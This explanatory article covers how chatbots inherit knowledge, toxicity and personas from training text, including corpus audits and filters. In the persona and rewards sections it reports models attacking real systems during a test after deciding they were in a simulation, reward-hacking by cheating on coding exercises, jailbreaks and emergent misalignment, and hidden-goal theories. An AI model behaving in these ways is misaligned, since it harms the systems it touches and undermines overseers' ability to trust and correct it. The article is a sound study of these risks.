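# What Chatbots Inherit from Human Text: Useful Knowledge, Toxicity and Personas

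## How a chatbot is made from human text

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary written language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network (layers of simple computing units with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) that takes in a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Companies train the model on a corpus, a huge collection of mostly human-written text that includes web pages, forum threads, encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers and program code. The corpus contains proofs and sound medical advice, but also slurs, rumours and scams. People often argue that a chatbot must therefore take on the harmful parts of human writing along with the useful ones. This is plausible, but some steps in the argument are better supported than others.

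### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Frequent English words usually get their own token, while rare words and text in other languages break into more pieces. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

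The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model with a toy vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces the chatbot's whole reply, whether useful or toxic.

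Training uses the same prediction on text whose next token is already known. At each position the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token the author actually wrote, and records −log p as a penalty. The training loss is the average of these penalties over a passage of T tokens:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a token to which the model gave probability 1, 0.82 for a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 for a probability of 0.08. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

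The formula does not depend on what the text is about. Suppose a geometry page ends a statement of Pythagoras's theorem with the words "the other two sides", and a forum post reads "you are a complete idiot". If the model gave "sides" and "idiot" a probability of 0.5 each, the loss would be 0.69 for both, and training would raise both probabilities. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) restates the rule in terms of rewards. The token in the dataset gets a positive reward and every other token gets exactly zero, so a kinder word than "idiot" would get no reward. The other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

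*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out the standard result that a language model's training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the corpus. The expected loss is the sum of a constant and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. If 3% of replies to a certain kind of post open with a slur, the ideal model gives slurs a 3% probability at the start of such a reply. No real model reaches this ideal, because data, network size and the optimisation procedure all fall short.

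The probabilities a model assigns to the next token depend on the preceding text. A model that has learned where slurs do and don't occur is therefore unlikely to put them into a chemistry paper. Training treats each token equally, but not each kind of text, so a kind that fills half the corpus supplies half the corrections to the model. Developers decide how much of each kind to include.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that training a language model favours predictable and coherent text but has no means of enforcing correctness. This helps explain fabrication, in which a model makes up a false statement that appears in no source.

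The standard training loss treats an insult and a theorem alike, but developers can choose a different objective. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five objectives that include human preferences from the start. They favoured conditional training, in which a separate model scores the text and the language model learns to predict tokens given the score. This method maintained performance on ordinary tasks and met the preferences much better than standard training with a later correction. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same approach, still recommends keeping the offending text in the training data.

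### Where the text comes from

Barolo notes that the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually share basic facts about their training text, such as its size, main sources and knowledge cutoff (the date at which collection stopped), but keep its detailed composition private. Developers of fully open models disclose more. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data behind every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The main training mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens.

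| Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages with mathematical content | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Research papers with their mathematical notation intact | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

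Wikipedia is only a small part of the text used to train a chatbot. Forums are not listed separately because they are part of the web crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that sort crawled pages by topic and by format. Their 24 formats include academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model could not reliably distinguish them. Forum text can also enter in a later, smaller training stage, where Ettinger and colleagues used 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit.

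The mix of training data varies from model to model. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) lists web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. It reports 29 trillion training tokens in all and a four-phase stretch in which the share of code rises from 40% to 70%. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.2 trillion tokens, including both books and synthetic data. How much of a corpus is toxic depends heavily on how it was filtered and on who measures it.

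### From base model to chatbot

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the corpus token by token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days, including two short extensions, while everything afterwards took roughly 9. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work with GPT, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a sensible next line in a list of exercises.

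Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and the textbook divides it into three steps. In instruction tuning, developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of requests with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses, with the same kind of loss as before. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same request, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one and less likely to produce the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic.

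Preference alignment matters most for harmful output, because it gives the model examples of what not to write. But preferences are a rough signal, since the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer is false. Post-training can therefore introduce faults that the model did not learn from its pretraining text.

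Post-training aims at the assistant persona, the helpful character that the chatbot writes as by default. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this persona is one of many characters the model had already learned to imitate in pretraining. Even without post-training, a base model can serve as a crude assistant if its input opens with a few sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully.

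The boundary between pretraining and post-training is no longer clear. Ettinger and colleagues put example instructions and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage before post-training, and more than half of that stage's data came from sources they label synthetic. The developers of A.X K2 also mixed instruction-style data into the later part of pretraining. A recent base model has already been trained on plenty of assistant-like text, so testing it no longer isolates the effect of human writing.

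### What a reply owes to the system prompt and to retrieval

Some of what a chatbot writes comes from text it receives when it answers, with no change to its weights. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the chatbot's name, tone and character and list what it should refuse, so a chatbot may be rude because its operator asked for rudeness. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.

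In retrieval, the program fetches web pages or posts while answering and adds them to the model's input. Chatbots often get recent facts, links and quotations this way. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, so to describe events in the summer of 2025 accurately, it would have to draw on retrieved pages or the user's own messages. An attacker can also hide commands in a retrieved page, which is called prompt injection. The input also includes earlier turns of the conversation, which a user can use to steer the tone.

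Suppose a chatbot writes that a certain teacher has a criminal record. The sentence looks the same whether the model learned the claim from a page in its training data, the software had just retrieved it, the user supplied it, or the model made it up.

### The argument, step by step

1. Corpora hold both useful and harmful text. This is near-certain for any large web crawl. Only the amounts are open.
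2. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both. This is near-certain wherever developers use the standard loss, since it follows from the formula.
3. The base model can therefore produce both. This is likely, but it needs evidence. Filters may have removed most of the harmful text, and a small remainder may be too little to learn from.
4. Post-training makes harmful output rarer without removing the ability to produce it. Both halves need evidence, and the second half is much the harder to establish.
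5. Some harm therefore reaches users. It takes little to document that harm occurs. That it came from the corpus needs evidence in each case.

Step 5 requires only a low failure rate. If one reply in a million is harmful, a service that sends a hundred million replies a day sends a hundred harmful ones a day. But steps 1 to 4 could all be true even if most of the harm users encounter comes from system prompts, retrieved pages, fabrication or badly chosen rewards. The argument identifies one source of harm but does not establish how much of the total harm comes from it.

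"Harm" is also too loose a word to test. Three kinds of output matter here, and they call for different checks.

Toxic output is rude, hateful or threatening language. For example, a student might ask for comments on an essay and the chatbot might reply, "Only a moron would hand this in." Researchers usually measure toxicity with an automatic classifier that scores the wording.

Defamatory output is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that is passed on to someone else and damages the person's reputation, though the legal tests differ between countries. For example, a chatbot might tell a prospective patient that "Dr Orla Finnick lost her licence for insurance fraud", when the (imaginary) Dr Finnick never lost it. A toxicity classifier could pass this sentence because it is polite, so someone has to check the facts.

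Manipulative output influences a person's beliefs or actions by exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons, for instance through guilt, false urgency or flattery. A companion chatbot might write, "If you log off now, I'll know you never cared about me." A judge has to consider how such a reply influences the reader, because the wording and the facts aren't enough to decide whether it is manipulative. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, is closely related and often harder to spot because people enjoy it.

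### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Theorists can derive what a model would learn under ideal training, which supports steps 2 and 3 but gives no rates for real systems. Researchers can measure step 1 by counting the harmful pages in a corpus, but the count does not show what a model does with those pages. In prompting tests, they give a model many openings and score the continuations. These tests prove that the model can produce harmful text and show how often it does so under those prompts, but they do not show where the text came from. To show cause, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text and compare the results. Such experiments are expensive, so they are generally limited to models far smaller than commercial ones. Studies of a model's internal activity bear on step 4 because they can reveal whether the mechanisms that produce hostile writing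 remain after post-training. Public incidents prove that harm reached somebody. Court records add documents, the parties' accounts and sometimes a ruling on liability, but a court can decide liability without finding out whether the offending sentence came from the corpus.

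## Theories of what a model takes from its text

A model that predicts hostile forum posts well might have learned only which words tend to follow which, or it might have learned what sort of person writes such posts and be able to write as that person about anything. The difference matters for steps 3 and 4 of the argument, because filtering the corpus or training the model further should affect a word pattern and a character differently. Some researchers think the main cause of harm in current chatbots is instead the rewards used in post-training.

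### Recombined text

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the word-pattern view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021; "stochastic" means "involving chance"). A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training data contains only the forms, so in their view a language model can recombine words but has no access to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning, because people interpret any text by building a partial picture of who wrote it and what that person meant, even when nobody meant anything.

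Bender and colleagues hold that a model can produce an insult without any concept of what an insult is. They expect models to pick up and amplify both subtle biases and openly abusive language, because web text overrepresents some people and viewpoints. GPT-2, for example, learned from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Bender and colleagues are also wary of filters that work on single words, because deleting every page that contains a slur also deletes pages where the people it targets reclaim the word. They would rather have developers choose and document the text from the start.

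A model could inherit insults whether or not it understands them, so the claim about abuse does not depend on the claim about understanding. The evidence against understanding also came from the models of the time, such as BERT, which did well on comprehension tests partly by exploiting accidental cues. Researchers showed this by removing the cues. The narrower claim still relevant here is that a language model produces text with no intent to communicate and no model of the world or the reader. If so, a model contains hostile phrases but nothing that corresponds to a hostile writer.

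### A mixture of writers

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text well requires a model to infer who is writing. He accepts that the model sees only text and that the corpus as a whole contradicts itself. But most individual documents are fairly consistent, so clues about the author help to predict the next sentence.

Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A. Another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both, even where the sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier identified the type of author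 with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

He found the same pattern in an older experiment on real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron learned to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Both networks learned from form alone, yet kept usable information about the writer. That counts against the strictest version of the parrot view, though not against its warning about abuse.

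A short formula expresses the idea. Let k stand for a kind of writer. The probability of a given next sentence is the sum, over all kinds of writer, of the probability that this kind is writing and produces that sentence. Each term in the sum splits into two factors:

p(next | context) = Σₖ p(k | context) × p(next | k, context)

Bayes's rule supplies the first factor, from how common each kind of writer is in the corpus and how likely that kind was to produce the text so far:

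p(k | context) = p(k) × p(context | k) / Σⱼ p(j) × p(context | j)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that abusive writers produce 5% of a corpus. Their first sentence is hostile with probability 0.6, and their next is toxic with probability 0.5. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. Without any preceding text, the model's chance of producing a toxic sentence is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5%.

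Now the text opens with a hostile sentence. The probability that the writer is abusive and opens this way is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030. The probability that the writer is not abusive and opens this way is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The chance that the writer is abusive, given the hostile opening, is 0.030 / 0.049, or about 61%, and the chance of a toxic next sentence rises to 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.01, or about 31%. The same arithmetic applies to other cases if the chance of a toxic sentence depends only on the kind of writer.

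| Text so far | Chance the writer is abusive | Chance the next sentence is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.5% |
| An opening that is not hostile | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| A hostile opening | 61% | 31% |
| A hostile opening and one toxic sentence | 99% | 49% |
| A hostile opening, after a filter cuts abusive writers to 0.5% of the corpus | 13% | 7.4% |

A polite opening lowers the risk of toxic text but does not remove it. One toxic sentence makes another more likely, even if the model wrote the first one. The filter cuts the share of abusive writers to a tenth, but it cuts the risk after a hostile opening only to about a quarter, because such an opening still makes it more likely that the text comes from one of the abusive writers who remain.

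The formula describes what an ideal predictor of such a corpus would do. It is true of any probabilities, however one divides up the writers, so it is not evidence about what happens inside a network. The evidence that real networks do something similar comes from experiments like Andreas's. He claims only that current models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then shape the output. They also fail at this. A version of GPT-3 wrote that a narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother always made it when the narrator was a child.

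The pseudonymous writer janus popularised a similar picture in 2022, describing the base model as a "simulator" of many text-producing processes. Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), compare a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot never commits to one and instead gives answers that fit its earlier ones, each narrowing the set of objects still possible. They argue that a chatbot likewise keeps a set of possible roles open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, though the network need not contain an explicit list of those roles. On this account, a hostile character can emerge late in a conversation that began politely without having been hidden there from the start.

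### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply the simulator idea to finished chatbots and credit janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others, with the groundwork. Their model makes two claims:

1. In pretraining, language models become able to simulate diverse personas. These draw on the entities in the training data, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and fictional AI systems.
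2. Post-training refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are primarily interacting with that persona.

They conclude that one can understand a chatbot's behaviour "largely" through the Assistant's traits. They do not claim that the persona explains everything, that it stays the same in every context, or that post-training teaches no new skills. For example, the model learns Anthropic's format for calling software tools during post-training, because no character in the corpus knew it.

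The second claim applies Bayes's rule again, this time to possible versions of the Assistant. A base model leaves open whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a response y to an input x, raises the probability of characters who would answer that way and lowers the probability of the others:

p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, persona)

Under this rule, the probability of a rude Assistant can become very low without reaching zero, and a conversation can supply evidence that raises it again. Marks and colleagues explain one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a chatbot's refusals) this way. The prompt shows the Assistant complying with one harmful request after another, until the model expects the character to comply. They explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful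 behaviour, by asking what sort of person would give the bad answers. The rule is an idealisation, since training adjusts weights and does not compute these probabilities. Marks and colleagues also think a strict version of it goes too far.

The most telling behavioural evidence from Marks and colleagues is content that post-training had no apparent reason to teach. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Writers have long used a machine that turns everything into paperclips to illustrate AI takeover. The experiment suggests that the model drew a plausible goal from such writing, but it does not show that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that premise. In another example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person,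 wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The researchers also cite persona features, which are patterns of internal activity that occur both in text about a kind of character and when the Assistant behaves like that character.

### Behaviour that fits no human character

Some chatbot behaviour is unlike any person's. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning but told the user it was incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to think of a character who would respond to them that way.

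Marks and colleagues call these cases complicating evidence and attribute them to poor execution. An author whose character says that water boils at 50°C may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may be using the number to send a coded message. Only the coded message would show that the author was doing something other than portraying a character. They think ordinary chatbot errors resemble the first two cases. They compare the muddle over 3 + 5 to an actor with contradictory stage directions, since the model seems to predict both that the Assistant will say "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and that it knows arithmetic. They suggest that the gibberish strings exploit faults in the network that spoil its portrayal of the Assistant.

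This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports it and inhuman behaviour is treated as a bad performance, few observations can count against it.

In the forum discussion of the post, a reader made a related complaint about emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the training had left the model's character unchanged, the reader argued, supporters of the theory could have said that they expected that too. A co-author of the post replied that the code looked deliberately bad, and that the test is whether harmful behaviour rises above the original model's rate. Bayes's rule supports the reply. If malicious people write such code more often than others do, the examples should raise the odds of malice, however rare malice was to begin with. But Marks and colleagues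 do not say how large the rise should be, so the reader's request for surprising predictions made in advance is still fair.

Another reader objected to the description of AI assistants as astonishingly human-like, because a chatbot can write a whole file of code in one pass without tiring and starts the next session with no memory of the last. A model trained on the writing of aliens would presumably do the same, so these traits owe little to human text. A third reader answered that the training text still determines much of what a model can predict. A model trained only on alien text would learn chemistry but could not predict how a human would judge a moral dilemma. The exchange narrows the claim of inheritance, since human text can explain the characters and judgements in a chatbot's replies but not everything about how the machine works.

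### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a chatbot's agency belongs to the Assistant. By agency they mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred outcome about. They describe a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, the language model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
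- On the "operating system" view, the language model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which persona to use, and this mechanism can pursue an aim that none of the personas has.

The router, which switches between personas, makes manipulation especially hard to trace to its source. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier persona. Users would stay longer even though no persona had that goal, so searching the corpus for manipulative characters would not find the cause.

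The experiments so far do not settle the matter, and Marks and colleagues think they do little to favour one view over another. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which the model tends to favour, and a program for poisoning a city's water, which it tends to avoid. When the model finished the user's sentence, it wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It leaned the same way across 50 versions of the test, while the base model was usually close to even, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines. On the other hand, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a programming file. A base model might do the same,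 but a hidden agent with steady goals would have no obvious reason to.

The forum essay *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* questions the monster picture's assumption that there is a single coherent entity under the mask, and suggests there may be only more masks. The dispute also matters for training. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* considers three common training methods and concludes that what each achieves depends on how much of the behaviour the persona explains.

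In Anthropic's summary of the work, Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona is an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less confident that it fully explains this behaviour, or that it will continue to explain it as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Their doubt is reasonable because neural networks that began with random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without human games to imitate. Rewards can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona to select.

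### Rewards as the main source of harm

Some critics attribute harmful behaviour mainly to post-training rewards. Sycophancy is the simplest example. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes the model agree more often. One reader of the persona post suggested that GPT-4o's "parasitic" hold on some users had no counterpart in the pretraining text and came from training for engagement. The second claim is more plausible than the first, because human writing is full of flattery and clinging affection. Rewards may have selected and strengthened a manner that the model already had.

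Jan Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026) proposes a way that reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, could shape a model's personas. Suppose a coding exercise gives full marks to a program that cheats. Training on it teaches the model that cheating is acceptable in general, and also that it is acceptable in exercises like this one. Other training cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the narrower one. With enough reward training, Betley argues, the model adopts in each context the persona most likely to earn the reward there, including that persona's beliefs. The same chatbot could then be courteous in conversation and ruthless in a difficult programming task.

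Betley's example involves Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems during a test. In its reasoning, the model wrote that publishing a particular software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the authorities that had certified its connections, though they were genuine. Betley suggests that training had encouraged this belief, since a model gains nothing by concluding that its surroundings are real if exercises reward break-ins and never penalise them. He is fairly confident in the framework but says it is "far from being proven", and he reports no new experiments.

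According to a comment on *RL creates split personas*, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of ways to cheat for reward, and the model became strongly reward-seeking but not broadly malicious. This fits poorly with the persona account, since a character who cheats might be expected to be malicious in other ways too. The commenter suggests the two are compatible because the model often concludes that its developers wanted the cheating, so its character is following instructions rather than being malicious. Inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompt, works on the same principle.

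*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the persona picture fails altogether for models given heavy reward training. Its example is a model trained on the writing of rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Fine-tuning on good dialogues moves the output away from Larry's without erasing him. Heavy reward training, however, can make a model's written reasoning hard for people to follow. None of the three characters reasons that way, so this training must do more than select among human characters. The essay does not show that rewards also create hostile or manipulative replies.

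*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* extends the worry to future systems. Training text contains no real example of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to go beyond any character it had read about. One reader replied that the traits reinforced throughout post-training would probably persist.

Betley's version of the rewards account still depends on the corpus, because rewards select among characters that came from human text. The stronger version doesn't require this, so even a perfectly clean corpus could produce a harmful chatbot. The table shows what each account predicts. Some entries are inferences, especially for the parrot view, because Bender and colleagues wrote before most of the relevant experiments.

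| Account | Filtering the corpus | Fine-tuning | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined text | Less abuse in the output, but good uses of the same words disappear too | Changes stay close to the wording of the examples | Patterns of words and phrases, with nothing that stands for a writer's intent |
| Mixture of writers | Less abuse, but a hostile prompt still brings out the hostile writers who remain | Some kinds of writer become more likely, along with their other habits | A record of the writer's traits that researchers can read and use to control the output |
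| Persona selection | Fewer bad models for the Assistant; adding good ones should also help, as Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 | Each example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so narrow training can have broad effects | Mostly the same features for the Assistant as for characters in the corpus, formed before post-training |
| Post-training rewards | Little effect on harm that the rewards teach | Harm follows what was rewarded and may appear only in similar contexts | Features that depend on context or are missing from the base model |

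## What the training text contains and what filters remove

How much filtering can change a chatbot depends on how much harmful text the corpus holds and how much of it the filters catch. Researchers have audited public corpora to measure both. These corpora usually start with Common Crawl, which supplied about three quarters of Olmo 3's main training mix. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it. That leaves the filtering to whoever turns the archive into training data.

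### Counting harmful pages

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made one of the first large counts of hate speech in Common Crawl. They took a random 1% of the files in a release from late 2020, filtered them by language, and checked the remaining 5.8 million pages with three methods. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%. The totals are close, but the methods often flagged different pages. The word list's figure counts only pages with at least three matches, and 17.78% of pages had at least one.

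C4 is a corpus made from an April 2019 release of Common Crawl, and Google trained its T5 models on it. Its developers deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, which someone had first compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this step in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). It removed a larger share of the text than of the pages, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

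Much of the deleted text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary and found that only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they come from a model trained on tweets and census data, but the gap is large and fits Bender and colleagues' warning about filters that work on single words.

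A word list can't be used to distinguish a page that encourages suicide from one that helps people considering it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each page by its intent. They labelled 3 million English pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. A "toxic" page promotes some kind of harm, a broader meaning than rude or hateful language. A "topical" page discusses harm without promoting it, as a news report or a clinic's advice might.

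| Kind of page | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, including misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

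A page can fall under several headings, so the toxic rows add up to slightly more than their total. Sexual pages make up a much smaller share of the filtered corpora than of the raw crawl, but the share of hate is just as large and the share of misinformation is larger. FineWeb also has a higher share of toxic pages about self-harm, which are mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. A kind of harmful page can become a larger share of the corpus even while its number falls, because quality filters throw out many shopping sites. Mendu and colleagues found that news, health and law take up more of what remains.

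GPT-4o's labels contain errors. On 491 pages that two specialists had labelled by hand, 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, those figures fell to 73% and 61%, partly because it mistook pages that reported hateful statements for hateful pages. The test pages included many difficult cases, so the error rates on ordinary pages may differ.

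Mendu and colleagues' figure for hate and violence is roughly a twentieth of Luccioni and Viviano's figure for hate speech. The samples come from different years, but the different definitions probably explain more of the gap, since far more pages contain hateful words than are meant to promote hatred. A percentage for "the toxic part of the web" therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

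In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora. They trained a tokenizer on a sample of each one, so that phrases repeated often enough became single tokens, and had a language model sort the tokens with the help of web searches. They counted as pollution anything related to pornography, gambling, online games or video sites, along with meaningless fragments. The polluted share ranged from 0.50% to 83.38% across the corpora. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, it was 35% in 2021 and 80% in 2026, and it varied widely in between.

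Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so those figures are not shares of pages. The count leaves out most everyday words, while spam repeats the same long phrases. The figures also don't measure toxicity in the sense of insults and threats. They show how much depends on the cleaning, because five of the more carefully curated corpora were below 1%.

Outsiders can't run such counts on the private corpora behind most commercial chatbots, but a model's vocabulary can hint at what they contain. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography, gambling or scams. A long phrase gets its own token only if it appears often, so these phrases must have been common in the text used to build the vocabulary, though OpenAI may have cleaned that text further before training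 the model.

### How filters decide what to drop

Developers can make a word-list filter less strict by removing a page only when listed words exceed a set share of its text. For the German model described in *From Data to Device* (2026), the threshold was 0.005, or one listed word in every 200, so a single swear word would not get a long article removed. Other developers block pages by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address.

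Word lists miss new expressions and innocent-looking combinations. The Chinese phrases for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" are harmless on their own, but Zhang and colleagues found that together they name a gambling brand. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora they studied, 96% appeared in only one corpus, so a list based on one corpus would miss most of the pollution in the others.

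A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead, and can use the whole page. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model released in 2025, used an existing language model to turn each page into a list of numbers summarising its content, then a small neural network to turn those numbers into a toxicity score. They trained a separate network for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and German. The training examples had ratings for bias over race, gender, religion and disability, and for violence and abuse. An example counted as toxic if any rating was above zero. The developers then ranked the pages in each language by score and removed the top 5%.

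The rule removes 5% of pages regardless of what they contain. If 2% of the pages in a language are toxic, it must delete at least three harmless pages for every two toxic ones. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages remain. With a fixed score cutoff, the amount removed depends on the text. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used such a cutoff for its Hindi corpus, moving pages with a toxicity score above 3 to a separate file for research on toxicity. These made up 498,892 of 83.6 million pages, or 0.6%.

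Apertus's developers also exempted code, mathematics and some web pages from the toxicity filter because they considered them clean enough already. The exempt web pages were those that another classifier had judged educational. They supplied the English web text for the first stage of pretraining, so the exemption covered a good deal of the training text.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for text that the Swiss project had filtered for training. A search of part of the educational pages for "vaccines cause autism" found sites that argue for the claim and sites that refute it. A search of the German text for a phrase meaning "shut your trap" found many matches, including a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. The searches show that abusive phrases and medical misinformation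 survived the filtering, but not how much of either, because someone would have to read the matches to judge which are abusive or misleading.

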